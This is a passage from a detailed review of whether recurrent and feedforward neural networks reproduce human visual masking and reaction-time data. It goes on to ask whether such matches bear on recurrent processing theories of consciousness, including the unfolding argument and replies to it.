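Reaction times alone can't easily distinguish these accounts, because both predict slower responses to hard pictures. The accounts differ on whether the visual representation itself changes over time. Brain recordings by Xie and colleagues suggest that it shifts towards higher-level features in an object-selective region. RTNet's visual layers would show no such shift.

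RTNet could also produce masking without visual recurrence. If a mask replaced the target after a few passes, later passes would add evidence from the mask to totals that still contained evidence about the target. The earlier the mask came, the less evidence for the target would accumulate, and the more easily a wrong answer could win. This should give a type A masking curve. An accumulator fed by a feedforward network could therefore produce both a masking curve and human-like reaction times.

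### Answering at a beep

When people choose when to answer, it is hard to measure how much extra time helps them. They take longer on hard pictures, so their slow answers are often less accurate than their fast ones. For example, if people answer easy pictures in 500 ms with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 900 ms with 70% accuracy, sorting the answers by speed would make extra time look harmful, even if it would help with both kinds of picture.

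In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by telling people when to answer. Their 148 participants saw photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven, and had to click on the right category at a beep. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the picture appeared, and this delay was the same throughout a block of trials. The picture stayed on until the person responded. Some people saw the photographs in colour or greyscale, and others saw versions with added noise or blur.

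The team compared the results with four kinds of network that can produce outputs at several points in their processing, and matched five successive outputs to the five beep times. One was a recurrent network of the same type as BLnet, and two were feedforward networks with readouts at different depths. The fourth, CNet, is a feedforward network whose blocks pass signals on with a delay, so its early outputs depend on incomplete information.

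People's accuracy rose gradually with time. CNet's rose similarly and came closest to the human curves. CNet was also the only network whose results across the 16 categories correlated above 0.5 with people's. The recurrent network was among the worst on both measures, which surprised the team because modellers of human object recognition usually favour such networks.

Training probably explains much of this result. A version of CNet without the delays matched people about as well as the full version, so the delays can't be the main reason for its success. Training penalized both versions less for errors in early answers, which encourages accuracy to rise gradually, whereas BLnet's original training penalizes errors equally at every step. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence against lateral recurrence itself.

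The human curve also includes non-visual delays, because people had to move a mouse to one of 16 buttons, and most could not do so within 500 ms. The team replaced missing responses with a random category, which pulled accuracy towards the chance level of about 6%, although leaving out those trials gave similar overall results. Networks have no such motor delay, so a network whose first output follows a complete feedforward sweep will look too accurate compared with people who may have recognised the picture but had no time to click.

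Noise and blur also complicate the comparison. They reduced the networks' accuracy much more than people's, even at the last step. A network can therefore score poorly because it is inaccurate on degraded pictures, even if its accuracy improves with time as people's does.

Subramanian and colleagues considered using masks to limit people's time but used a beep instead. A network normally receives the picture for as long as it runs, so they wanted people to be able to see the picture until they answered. Their curves therefore show the effect of limiting processing time, whereas a mask limits viewing time. A conversion from time steps to milliseconds that works for one may be wrong for the other.

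More recent work has also limited viewing time instead of response time. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) reports that people identified 96% of isolated objects and 94% of objects in full images when they could take their time. With 50 ms presentations, these figures fell to 83% and 71%. The larger drop for full images fits earlier evidence that backgrounds make recognition harder when viewing is brief. However, we can't tell how long recognition takes from accuracy at two viewing times.

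CNet did well in the beep experiment but poorly in the digit experiment by Rafiei and colleagues, where the network itself determined when to respond. All 60 people took longer on difficult images, but only 23 of the 60 copies of CNet did. CNet predicted people's reaction times 20.3% as well as people predicted one another's, compared with 64.4% for BLnet. The two experiments used different tasks and pictures, and they also measured different things. The beep experiment measured how accuracy improves with time across many pictures, and a network can learn this pattern by making all its early answers worse. To predict reaction times when people choose when to answer, a network must also take longer on the same pictures that people do.

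## Checking whether recurrence explains the match

CNet is a feedforward network, yet it came closer to people in the beep experiment than a recurrent network did. A recurrent network can also match people for reasons that have little to do with recurrence. Adding recurrent connections gives a network more weights, more computation for each picture and a memory of the previous picture. Any of these could produce the match, so a modeller needs control networks that each differ in one of them and are otherwise as similar as possible.

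### Networks of equal size

BLnet has more than twice as many parameters as the same network without lateral filters, and larger networks usually recognise objects better. Spoerer and colleagues therefore enlarged this feedforward network in three ways and trained every version on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 11.0 million | 58.4% |
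| Feedforward, larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.5% |
| Feedforward, more feature maps | 40.0 million | 60.3% |
| Feedforward, more layers | 28.9 million | 62.7% |
| BLnet | 28.9 million | 64.4% |

(BLnet's score is higher here than the 62.6% in the earlier table because Sörensen and colleagues lost some accuracy when they moved its weights to different software.)

The apparent benefit of recurrence depends on which control the modeller picks. BLnet beats the network with larger filters by almost 8 percentage points but the deeper network by less than 2. The network with larger filters is a weak control because it overfitted, doing better than the baseline on its training pictures and worse on new ones. The deeper network is the hardest control to beat, although it has more layers than BLnet.

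A comparison can also be unfair to the recurrent network. Nayebi and colleagues found that networks with simple recurrence did not outperform feedforward networks, but Spoerer and colleagues point out that the simple recurrent network in that comparison had only 39 to 45% as many parameters as the feedforward networks. They also checked whether BLnet's lead came from its separate normalisation statistics for each time step. Without any batch normalisation, BLnet scored 58.6% and the deeper feedforward network 52.5%, so the lead did not depend on those statistics.

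These controls test whether recurrence helps a network recognise pictures. They can't test whether a mask interferes with recognition, because an ordinary feedforward network keeps no information about the target when the mask appears. The modeller has to change the recurrent connections to test the mask's effect.

### Removing or replacing the recurrent connections

The simplest test is to run a recurrent network for only one step. Kang and colleagues included such a network among the 23 they trained on overlapping pieces of clothing. It had the same connections and number of parameters as their standard recurrent network, but it had to name both pieces at the first step, before any recurrent signal could contribute. It did worse than all the other recurrent networks and the feedforward ones, so the extra parameters alone did not explain the other recurrent networks' success. However, the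 one-step network also did less computation, so the test doesn't separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of more computation.

A modeller can set the recurrent weights to zero after training, as Wyatte and colleagues did with feedback. But the remaining weights were trained with recurrent input, so accuracy may drop simply because removing that input disrupts the network. Training another network without those connections from the start avoids this problem.

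Removing the lateral connections from BLnet in a masking experiment would show only that the network needs some kind of memory. Without these connections, the target can't affect the network after it disappears, so an answer read during the mask would depend on the mask alone, and accuracy would be at chance for every SOA. A better control keeps the memory but replaces the learned connections with simple decay, as in the "Time Decay" model of Nayebi and colleagues. Removal is more useful in a network with both lateral and top-down connections, because either kind can still carry information about the target when the other is gone.

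Testing a network with random weights shows how much of a match comes from the architecture, the images and the readout. An untrained BLnet was a surprisingly strong control for reaction times, and no feedforward network matched them significantly better. An untrained network could also retain a trace of the target while the mask is shown, and a trained readout might extract enough from it to produce a type A curve. In that case, the curve would not be evidence of what the network had learned about objects.

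Another test is to change the mask. With a single mask, a modeller can usually adjust its strength, or the number of steps before it appears, until the effect is as large as in people. If those settings then stay fixed, the model's result with a second mask is a prediction. Maguire and Howe's line and photograph masks suit this test well, because adjusting the masks' overall strength could not make the more effective one switch between 13 and 80 ms.

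### Why depth can stand in for time

The justification for letting a deep feedforward network represent more recurrent processing than a shallow one comes from Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. The blocks of a residual network normally have separate weights. Liao and Poggio considered what happens if they all share the same ones. With h for the activity and K for the change that a block adds to its input:

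h(t) = h(t−1) + K(h(t−1))

The letter t can count blocks in a stack or time steps in a single block that feeds its output back to itself. The calculation is the same if the stacked blocks are identical. For example, if K moves a unit halfway from its current value to 1, a unit that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9, whether three blocks each act once or one block acts three times.

Liao and Poggio tested the idea on small photographs from ten categories. Residual networks lost little accuracy when their blocks shared weights. A recurrent network with two interconnected stages and shared weights did better than residual networks with more parameters and separate weights. Accuracy also rose as this kind of network ran for more steps, from 2 to 3, 5 and 10.

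They wanted to explain how a brain with about half a dozen areas between the eye and inferior temporal cortex could resemble networks with hundreds of layers. They proposed that each area performs several layers' worth of computation by running repeatedly. They also conjectured that very deep networks succeed because they imitate recurrent computations.

The equivalence is exact only when the blocks share weights, which they generally don't in the ResNets used to represent recurrent processing in masking studies. The picture also enters the equation only once, as the starting value of h, so a mask could not be introduced afterwards. Liao and Poggio tried supplying the picture at every step. In a network with one stage, this reduced accuracy because it added the raw picture to the final representation. They thought constant input was more plausible in a network with several stages, where only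 the first would receive it.

Liao and Poggio predicted that a mask should disrupt recurrent computation within each area, and that recognition of a briefly flashed picture should keep improving if no mask follows. They did not simulate either case. BLresnet34 meets the first prediction but largely fails the second, since its recognition improves for only one step after the target disappears.

### What the unrolled network can show

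A modeller can extend the equivalence to masking by unrolling a network that receives input at every step. The layers that represent the first steps then receive the target and those that represent later steps receive the mask. If the copies share their weights, this feedforward network gives exactly the same answers as the recurrent one on every trial. No masking curve could distinguish them. (Philosophers draw a different lesson from the same fact when they ask whether recurrence matters for awareness.)

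The unrolled network is a useful control only if each copy can learn its own weights. The version that Spoerer and colleagues trained has 212.7 million parameters, compared with BLnet's 28.9 million, and predicted human reaction times less well. Both networks perform the same number of operations in the same order, so these can't explain the difference in prediction. It could come from using the same weights repeatedly, or from how training differs with seven times as many weights.

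Kang and colleagues compared deep and recurrent networks by computational depth, which they defined as the largest number of times that the input passes through a set of weights and a nonlinear operation before reaching the output. This equals the number of layers plus, in a recurrent network, the number of recurrent iterations. Computational depth predicted accuracy on overlapping clothes much better than the number of parameters did. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did almost as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten steps.

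The deep network's weights differed from those of the recurrent networks, and only the recurrent networks used the front object to interpret the one behind. The deep network had therefore apparently not just learned an unrolled version of the recurrent solution, so two networks can be equally accurate and work differently. Kang and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' method to their architecture combined with the order of the task. The recurrent networks had to name the front object first, while the feedforward networks had to name both objects at once.

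For masking, better recognition of occluded objects is therefore weak evidence for recurrence in particular, because a sufficiently deep feedforward network may recognise them equally well. A more specific test would check whether the mask disrupts the operation that only the recurrent network performs.

### Fifteen networks and sixteen ways to spoil a picture

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared people with an unusually wide range of networks. The researchers tested 231 people online and excluded 13 whose accuracy was below 70%. Participants saw an object for 50 ms, followed by either a blank screen or a 300 ms mask, and chose the object's category from eight options: person, cat, bird, tree, fire hydrant, building, bus and banana. The masks were photographs of scenes, scrambled until nothing was recognisable.

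The team degraded the pictures in 16 ways and kept plain objects on grey as a control. Two conditions put clutter behind the object. Four covered it with black blobs, four deleted parts of it, and four showed it through holes in a black surface. The last two scrambled its coarse or fine detail. Each person saw only some of these conditions, and different people did the masked and unmasked versions of the task. Everyone also saw the plain objects without a mask, and the groups did equally well on those.

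Masks lowered accuracy in the eight hardest conditions (p = 0.002) but not significantly in the nine easiest (p = 0.2). People also answered more slowly in the conditions where masks lowered accuracy more (r = 0.92). Maniquet and colleagues take both results as signs of recurrent processing, but both could also reflect difficulty, whatever its cause. The team called a condition easy if average accuracy was above 90%. If that average included masked trials, a condition in which the mask greatly lowered accuracy was more likely to count as hard, which would exaggerate the difference in masking's effect between hard and easy conditions.

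The 15 networks had between 4.5 million and 110 million parameters. Nine were recurrent, with lateral connections, top-down connections or both. Six were feedforward, including two that the researchers had deepened to match the size of large recurrent networks. The researchers either trained each network on ImageNet or used weights that others had trained on it. They then retrained each network 20 times on the eight categories, each time from different random settings.

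Larger networks recognised the degraded images better (r = 0.69), and this correlation was stronger in the hard conditions (r = 0.75) than in the easy ones (r = 0.55). Recurrence made no significant difference once the team controlled for size (p = 0.34). The largest network, the feedforward VGG16, was about 10% more accurate than the others on average.

Larger networks also tended to match people more closely on which conditions were hard (r = 0.67). VGG16 matched people best, with a correlation of 0.85. In both families that contained recurrent networks, the deepened feedforward network matched people better than any recurrent one did. The type of recurrent connection, lateral or top-down, and the layers it linked made little difference. For example, lateral connections in the first layer gave no special advantage on cluttered backgrounds.

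The researchers then compared the mistakes people and networks made. They counted how often each category received each wrong answer, such as a cat labelled as a bird, and correlated the human counts with each network's. Among the nine recurrent networks, the larger ones matched human mistakes less well (r = −0.84, p = 0.005). The feedforward networks showed no such decline (r = 0.36, p = 0.27). The decline was clearest in two large recurrent networks, and with so few networks, a couple of unusual ones can strongly affect the correlation. The 20 versions of each network also all started from the same ImageNet training.

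The networks saw every picture unmasked, and the team compared the same network answers with people's answers with and without masks. They also read each recurrent network's output at only one time step. The study is good evidence that adding recurrence to these networks doesn't make them more human-like on difficult pictures. It therefore didn't test whether a mask would affect the networks as it affects people, or whether their early time steps resemble masked vision.

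One comparison slightly supports the researchers' theory that masks remove recurrent processing. If they do, recurrent networks should match people better when there is no mask. With a mask, the average correlation with human mistakes was 0.15 for recurrent networks and 0.30 for feedforward ones. Without a mask, the averages were 0.30 and 0.36, so the feedforward networks' lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.06. Maniquet and colleagues do not report a test of this change, and the human data were noisy enough that it may mean little. It would be better to test the theory by reading the recurrent networks' output at every step. The first step should best match human responses with a mask, and the last step should best match responses without one.

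The results also suggest that showing these networks the same masks might not be enough. People did unexpectedly badly when they saw objects through many small holes in a black surface, while the networks performed well. The researchers suspect that so much black appearing suddenly interfered with people's vision. A mask also appears suddenly, and a network that receives it as a new grid of numbers may have nothing that corresponds to this disturbance.

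### Brain activity with and without a mask

Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022), in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks’ ability to capture recurrent processing*, analysed EEG recordings using the idea that network depth can stand in for time. The recordings came from 59 people in the experiment by Seijdel and colleagues, which combined masks with plain and complex backgrounds. The team trained ten copies each of ResNets with 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers.

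The team combined the five object categories with the four backgrounds to make 20 groups of pictures. Like Xie and colleagues, they compared the differences between responses in the brain with those in each layer of a network. They then tested how well a weighted combination of the layers predicted the brain's pattern at each moment. They fitted the weights to data from 44 people and tested them on data from the other 15, using different pictures. If depth represents recurrent processing, deeper networks should predict the unmasked recordings better, and all the networks should predict the masked ones equally well.

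As predicted, networks with 10 or more layers explained more of the brain signal than those with 4 or 6 from 90 to 250 ms after an unmasked target appeared. But the deeper networks also did better on masked trials, from about 90 to 122 ms and again from about 174 to 237 ms, with no significant difference in between. Either the mask left some recurrent processing intact, or depth helped for reasons unrelated to recurrence.

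Only the networks' early layers helped predict brain activity, which supports the second explanation. Layers beyond the ninth added nothing to the prediction in the 34-layer network, nor did layers beyond the seventh in the 18-layer network or beyond the fifth in the 10-layer network. If later layers represented later rounds of recurrent processing, they should have helped explain the later brain activity. The deeper networks' advantage seems to come from their early layers, perhaps because training a deep network gives those layers more useful filters.

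Even the best networks stayed far below the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well a perfect model could do given the variation between people. Loke and colleagues conclude that ResNets capture some recurrent processing but miss other kinds, such as inhibition. The 34-layer network's answers resemble those people give when images are unmasked, and the 10-layer network's resemble those people give when images are masked. Yet the two networks differed only briefly in how well they explained brain activity for unmasked images.

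For networks with 10 or more layers, the match to the brain began to differ between masked and unmasked trials at about 98 to 102 ms. Loke and colleagues infer that brain activity before 98 ms was purely feedforward and that recurrent signals began then. But as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, signals from the mask should have reached the EEG at about this time. Recurrent signals could therefore have started earlier without making the two kinds of trial differ.

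### Whether the first step is the feedforward sweep

Modellers often call a recurrent network's first step its feedforward sweep and its later steps recurrent processing. The first step is feedforward by construction, because the recurrent connections have no earlier activity to carry. But in Lamme's theory the feedforward sweep also extracts features and assigns categories, and a network's first step may not be able to do that.

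In the ImageNet tests by Sörensen and colleagues, BLnet reaches 91% of its final accuracy at the first step (57.0% versus 62.6%), while BLresnet34 reaches 53% (38.2% versus 71.7%) and BLresnet18 only 4% (2.9% versus 68.2%).

Several features of BLresnet18 probably combine to make it perform very badly at its first step. Half of each block's calculations happen in the lateral loop, so the first pass applies only half of the filters that an ordinary 18-layer ResNet would. This lack of depth can't be the whole explanation, since the seven-layer feedforward baseline in the first table scored 58.4%.

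Only the first of the eight steps lacks lateral input, so the shared normalisation statistics may suit it badly. Training also minimises the average error over the eight steps, so a network's first answer can be poor if the others are good. Late in BLresnet18's training, the average error rose while accuracy at the final steps still improved, which suggests that some early answers were getting worse. BLresnet34 shares all these features, but it is twice as deep, and half of it is apparently enough for a usable first pass. Sörensen and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between stability and expressivity affects shallow networks more.

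BLnet avoids two problems that arise when simulating masked trials with BLresnet18. If a modeller stopped BLresnet18 after one step, it would fail on nearly every picture, including clear ones that people recognise easily despite a mask. The modeller could instead treat the first two or three steps as the sweep, since the network may recognise clear pictures by then. But those steps include lateral signals, so the sweep would no longer be feedforward.

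The later steps aren't purely recurrent either. Spoerer and colleagues define time in BLnet as the number of complete feedforward sweeps. While the picture stays on, the second step is a second sweep of the same picture combined with lateral signals from the first, so an improvement at that step needs both. To measure what the lateral signals can do alone, the modeller would have to replace the picture with a blank after the first step.

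The brain has no clean boundary between the stages either, and researchers disagree about how long vision stays mostly feedforward. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* treats masked pictures shown for 200 ms as a fair match for feedforward networks because human processing is probably still mostly feedforward at that point. Yet the differences that Xie and colleagues attribute to recurrence began at 110 ms. So if a network matches people at some exposure duration, we can't tell from the match which stage of processing people had reached.

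### What delays between layers would change

Sörensen and colleagues suggest adding conduction delays, so that each layer receives a signal slightly later than the layer before it. In BLnet, which has only lateral recurrence, these delays would only postpone the network's answers.

With top-down connections, delays can determine whether feedback meets the target or the mask. In a network with seven layers and a delay of 10 ms for each connection, the target reaches the first layer at 0 ms and the seventh at 60 ms. If the mask follows the target at an SOA of 40 ms, it has reached the third layer by then. A signal sent directly from the seventh layer back to the first arrives at 70 ms, when the first layer is responding to the mask. Feedback theories of masking describe this kind of mismatch.

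If only recurrent connections take time, the target reaches the seventh layer at 0 ms and feedback returns to the first layer at 10 ms, while the target may still be on the screen. The mask arrives 30 ms too late to meet that first feedback signal. A modeller who leaves out the bottom-up delays may therefore miss an effect that feedback theories predict, or find it at the wrong SOAs. Including delays would also allow a sharper test, because if returning feedback causes the dip in a type B curve, lengthening the delays should move the dip to longer SOAs.

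Delays could produce masking even in a feedforward network. Skip connections give signals a short route and a long route to the same layer. If the long route is slower, signals about the mask on the short route could catch up with signals about the target on the long route and interfere with them. Breitmeyer and Ganz's original two-channel theory explained masking in a similar way. Sörensen and colleagues recommend networks with delays partly as a null model, because feedforward networks with realistic delays already show complex changes over time. If a recurrent network reproduced a masking curve and a feedforward network with delays and skip connections could not, that would be stronger evidence that recurrence explains the match.

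### A checklist for a claimed reproduction

- Did the network receive a mask, or did the modeller stop it early or compare its unmasked answers with those of masked people?
- Did masked and unmasked trials show the target for the same number of steps, with a blank in place of the mask on unmasked trials?
- Do feedforward networks of similar size and computational depth, trained on the same pictures, match people less well?
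- Does the match disappear when simple decay replaces the learned recurrent connections, or when the weights are random?
- Did the modeller fix the readout, the strength of the mask and the length of a time step before testing new masks and SOAs?
- If the claim concerns the feedforward sweep, can the network recognise clear pictures at its first step?
- Does the network match people on individual pictures and mistakes as well as on average accuracy, and how close does it come to the noise ceiling?
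- Do several copies of the network, each trained from scratch, give the same result?

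## What a match shows about awareness

Suppose a recurrent network passed every test on that list. It would be tempting to draw a conclusion about awareness:

1. In people, a mask removes awareness of the target by disrupting recurrent processing.
2. In the network, a mask takes effect because it disrupts recurrent processing.
3. Therefore, when no mask follows, the network has what awareness of the target requires.

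Researchers disagree about whether masks spare the feedforward sweep in people. It is easier to check whether a mask disrupts recurrent processing in the network, because a modeller can read the state of every unit. However, "disrupts" is a loose description, since the recurrent connections keep working after the mask appears. They now carry activity caused by the mask, while activity caused by the target fades.

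The effect also differs between the two cases. People stop seeing the target, whereas the network names it correctly less often.

A match also shows, at most, that the unmasked network has something awareness requires. A candle and a mouse both need oxygen, and neither would last in a sealed jar, but a candle burning in the open air isn't alive. To conclude that the unmasked network is aware, we would need recurrent processing to be sufficient for awareness as well as necessary. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) attribute this stronger claim to Lamme in *The Unfolding Argument*. But if the claim were true, the network's recurrent processing would be enough to show that it is aware, and the masking curve would be irrelevant.

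### How experimenters measure awareness

The simulations reproduce accuracy, d-prime or reaction times. The networks tested with masks have outputs for object categories but none for how visible the target was.

In human experiments, the most direct measure of awareness is a visibility rating, which the observer gives after each trial on a scale that might run from "saw nothing" to "saw it clearly". Experimenters can also measure detection with d-prime, or test discrimination by making the observer choose between two answers, such as left and right. These measures can disagree. An observer may report seeing nothing and still choose the correct direction more often than chance.

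The brain may have processed the target without awareness, or the observer may have seen something faint and reported seeing nothing. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, therefore distinguish a subjective threshold from an objective one. A target is below the subjective threshold if people say they did not see it. It is below the objective threshold if they also cannot tell what it was. Lamme's criterion, a d-prime of zero, is an objective threshold.

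Below the objective threshold, people do no better than chance when asked about the target directly, so experimenters look for indirect effects. Doerig and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small arrow appears for 14 ms and a larger arrow then masks it. People report which way the large arrow points. They respond faster when the small arrow points the same way, even when they are unaware of the small arrow.

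Damage to V1 can produce a wider gap between performance and awareness, known as blindsight. People with blindsight report no visual experience in part of their visual field but can accurately judge things that appear there. Kozuch regards blindsight as support for Lamme's theory. Without V1, the usual recurrent loops can't form, but areas such as V5, which specialises in motion, still receive signals through connections that bypass V1.

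### What a network would need

Accuracy and "visibility" can dissociate even in a simple model. Suppose a network ends each trial with a single number, e, which varies randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The network answers correctly if e is above zero and incorrectly otherwise, and it reports "seen" whenever e is more than 1.5 from zero in either direction.

This network is correct on 69% of trials and outputs "seen" on 18%. On "not seen" trials, it is still correct 65% of the time. The network has only one kind of evidence and two cut-offs, yet its results look like unconscious perception. Raising the cut-off for "seen" from 1.5 to 2 would increase the number of "not seen" trials without changing how the network processes the target.

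A harder test would use two conditions in which people are equally accurate but give different visibility ratings. The one-number network can't reproduce this if its randomness stays the same, because its accuracy then determines the average of e, which determines how often it reports "seen". A type B masking curve could provide such conditions, because accuracy is the same at a short SOA and at a longer one. If people's ratings differed between those SOAs, a model would need a second quantity that the mask affects separately. Lamme's theory suggests that the answer could depend mostly on the feedforward sweep, and the rating on recurrent signals.

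BLnet's entropy measures uncertainty about an answer, which is not the same as a visibility rating, because a person can see a smudge clearly and still have no idea what it is.

A modeller could instead train a second readout on people's ratings. It might predict the ratings well, but an output of "seen" would be a prediction about human observers, not a report on the network's own state. The same readout could run on a feedforward network.

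Cleeremans (2011) comes closer to modelling the gap, using neural networks to simulate how performance relates to awareness in several tasks. The models illustrate his view that a brain becomes conscious by learning about its own states, and that it must also learn to care about some of them more than others. His theory differs from Lamme's, which does not require a visual area to have such knowledge. Nobody appears to have modelled visibility ratings in a similar way when simulating masking in a recurrent convolutional network.

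### Which recurrence the theory requires

The only recurrent connections in BLresnet34 are lateral, yet it loses the target faster when a mask follows than when a blank does. The implications for Lamme's theory depend on which kind of recurrence is necessary for awareness.

Doerig and colleagues describe the theory as requiring top-down signals to cells that the feedforward sweep has already activated. In Michel and Doerig's example of seeing a face, face-selective cells respond during the sweep, then send signals back to cells that represent the face's shape and colour, changing those cells' activity. On this reading, lateral signals within one area are not enough.

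In Kozuch's more specific working version of the theory, a visible feature such as colour or motion is conscious if and only if a recurrent loop between V1 and a higher area represents it. For motion, the higher area is V5. Magnetic stimulation of V5 normally makes people see a small moving streak of light, but they don't see it if a second pulse suppresses V1 about 25 ms later. Kozuch takes this to mean that the second pulse breaks the loop.

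If awareness requires top-down loops, the third step of the tempting argument fails, because BLresnet34 loses accuracy under a mask even though its recurrence doesn't include them. This doesn't refute Lamme, who never claimed that masks can affect only systems with top-down loops.

A defender could accept lateral recurrence as enough for awareness, but a great many systems would then qualify. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that recurrent processing occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits that researchers don't associate with consciousness. Defenders would need to explain what makes some recurrence special, and a masking curve from a network with only lateral connections does little to help them do that.

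### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues go further and argue that no behavioural experiment can show that consciousness depends on recurrence. They apply this argument to every "causal structure" theory, meaning any theory in which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Besides Lamme's theory, their main example is integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called φ (phi) that is zero in any feedforward network.

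The argument has four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on people's reports.
- For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and vice versa.
- No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring what happens inside them.
- Researchers can't assume from the start that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

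The theory that consciousness requires recurrence is false if a feedforward network that behaves exactly like a conscious system is also conscious. If the network is not conscious, no report or behaviour could show this, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the recurrent tissue that processes sound in a person's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives the same spikes as the original tissue and sends out the same spikes. The person still says that the rain sounds like music, and every hearing test gives the same result. According to Doerig and colleagues, pulses from a magnetic coil or an electrode don't help tell the two apart, because the pulses are further inputs and the implant could match the tissue's response to them.

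*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a small example of two networks with different structures and the same behaviour. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. In the recurrent network, each of four units takes the product of the other three units' values at every step, and noise sometimes flips the result. After two steps, the original values of units 2, 3 and 4 have each entered the calculation for unit 1 twice, so they cancel out and leave unit 1's original value. With noise, unit 1 has that value 57.8% of the time.

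The feedforward network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. Two copies in a row also give the original value 57.8% of the time:

0.697 × 0.697 + 0.303 × 0.303 ≈ 0.578

The recurrent network has integrated information and the chain has none, but they give the same answers after two steps. Their answers differ after one step and after three. An experiment that reads a network at only one step may therefore miss a difference that is visible at others.

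A larger feedforward network removes this loophole for any fixed stretch of time. For a recurrent network of n units that runs for T steps, the same paper constructs a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units that reaches the same final states with the same probabilities but always has zero integrated information. Matching four units running for eight steps would take a feedforward network of 36 units.

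### Replies to the argument

Many defenders accept that twins exist but deny that they are counterexamples. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) objects to judging theories by whether two systems perform the same function, because empirical theories of consciousness are about mechanisms. On this view, Lamme is explaining how brains produce conscious vision. A device that produces the same reports by a different mechanism doesn't refute his explanation, just as an electric car doesn't refute an account of how petrol engines work.

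*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) illustrates the difference in mechanism with a toy system. The recurrent version has two physical registers that it overwrites at every step, so changing a register now affects what that register does later. The unfolded version computes each value once, in a separate component, and never overwrites it. Both versions give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they respond differently to internal changes. If consciousness depends on components that persist and interact, the unfolded version lacks something consciousness needs.

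Defenders can also point to experiments on people, such as the one on V5 and V1, in which researchers used pulses to disrupt a possible recurrent loop and asked people whether their experience changed. The researchers could interpret the answers without assuming Lamme's theory. Doerig and colleagues can reply that a feedforward twin would give the same answers to the same pulses. But we have better reason to trust a person's report than the twin's, because we know from our own case that brains like ours produce experiences. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports a similar objection, that first-person experience can validate reports in healthy adults but not in the substituted system.

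Herzog, Schurger and Doerig reject this appeal in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022). They argue that if integrated information theory is true, consciousness has no influence on anything we can measure, including what people say about it. The theory's supporters then can't trust the reports they base it on. This objection is strongest against theories that define consciousness by structure alone. Lamme also argues that recurrent signals group the parts of a scene and support learning, so in a human brain they do affect what people say and do.

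Another reply is that the argument would rule out too many theories. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory because a feedforward network can also make information widely available, by copying it from layer to layer for other processes to use. But a giant table listing the right response to every input could give the same answers without making information available to anything. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, generalises this into a dilemma. Suppose we replace a system with another that behaves identically. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes, the theory conflicts with the behavioural evidence, but if its prediction can never change, the theory only restates the behaviour and is trivial.

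Hoel accepts the dilemma and concludes that recurrent processing theories fail. Someone who finds this conclusion too sweeping can instead reject a premise, most obviously the ban on using brain activity as evidence. Cognitive scientists regularly use recordings and interventions to choose between mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour.

The claim that every recurrent system has a feedforward twin may also have limits. According to a talk hosted by the Asia Pacific Consciousness Network, the equivalence may apply only to static functions. Hoel cites proofs that a fixed feedforward network can't replace a recurrent network whose connections change as it learns. This could help Lamme's case, since he thinks recurrent signals strengthen synapses. The limit doesn't apply to BLnet or BLresnet34, because their weights stay fixed during a masking trial and unrolling them gives an exact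 feedforward twin.

The replies may therefore defend the theory without supporting the argument from a masked network. They rely on evidence from the brain and on people's reports of their own experience, and a network that matches people's key presses provides neither. A modeller can inspect the network's internal signals but has no independent evidence of experience to relate them to.

### When later stimuli change earlier ones

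Michel and Doerig challenge the claim that recurrent processing in visual cortex is sufficient for awareness. Their evidence comes from cases in which a later stimulus changes how an earlier one looks to people. If a red disk appears for 20 ms and a green disk replaces it for another 20 ms, people report one yellow disk. This result is consistent with Lamme's theory. Michel and Doerig cite estimates that recurrent processing occurs about 100 to 150 ms after a stimulus appears, so it could combine the two colours before anyone becomes aware of either.

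The same explanation doesn't work for effects that last much longer. In an experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, a vertical line appears in the centre of the screen, followed by pairs of lines farther and farther out. People see two streams of lines moving apart. If the lower half of the central line is slightly to the left or right of the upper half, this offset seems to travel along the stream, although the later lines are straight. The experimenters adjusted the size of the offset so that people could identify its direction about 75% of the time.

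When a later line had the opposite offset, the two offsets cancelled out and performance fell to chance, about 50%. This happened with gaps of up to 290 ms in all observers and up to 450 ms in half of them. Observers who knew how the display worked and tried to report only the central offset still failed at 290 ms.

Some information about the first offset must have survived until the second appeared, or the two could not have cancelled. The first offset is easy to see when no opposite offset follows, so it should be strong enough to trigger recurrent processing. The brain can't suppress this processing at 150 ms in response to a line that won't appear until 300 ms later. Michel and Doerig conclude that the first offset undergoes recurrent processing without people consciously seeing it.

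Lamme's supporters could say that people briefly experience the first offset but lose the experience before they can report it. Michel and Doerig think this reply would undermine the evidence from masking. Lamme infers that a masked target is invisible because an attentive observer with nothing else to do would have reported it. The observers in the offset experiment were also attentive and had nothing else to do. If they can have experiences they are unable to report, so can observers of masked targets, and masking no longer shows that awareness disappears when recurrence does.

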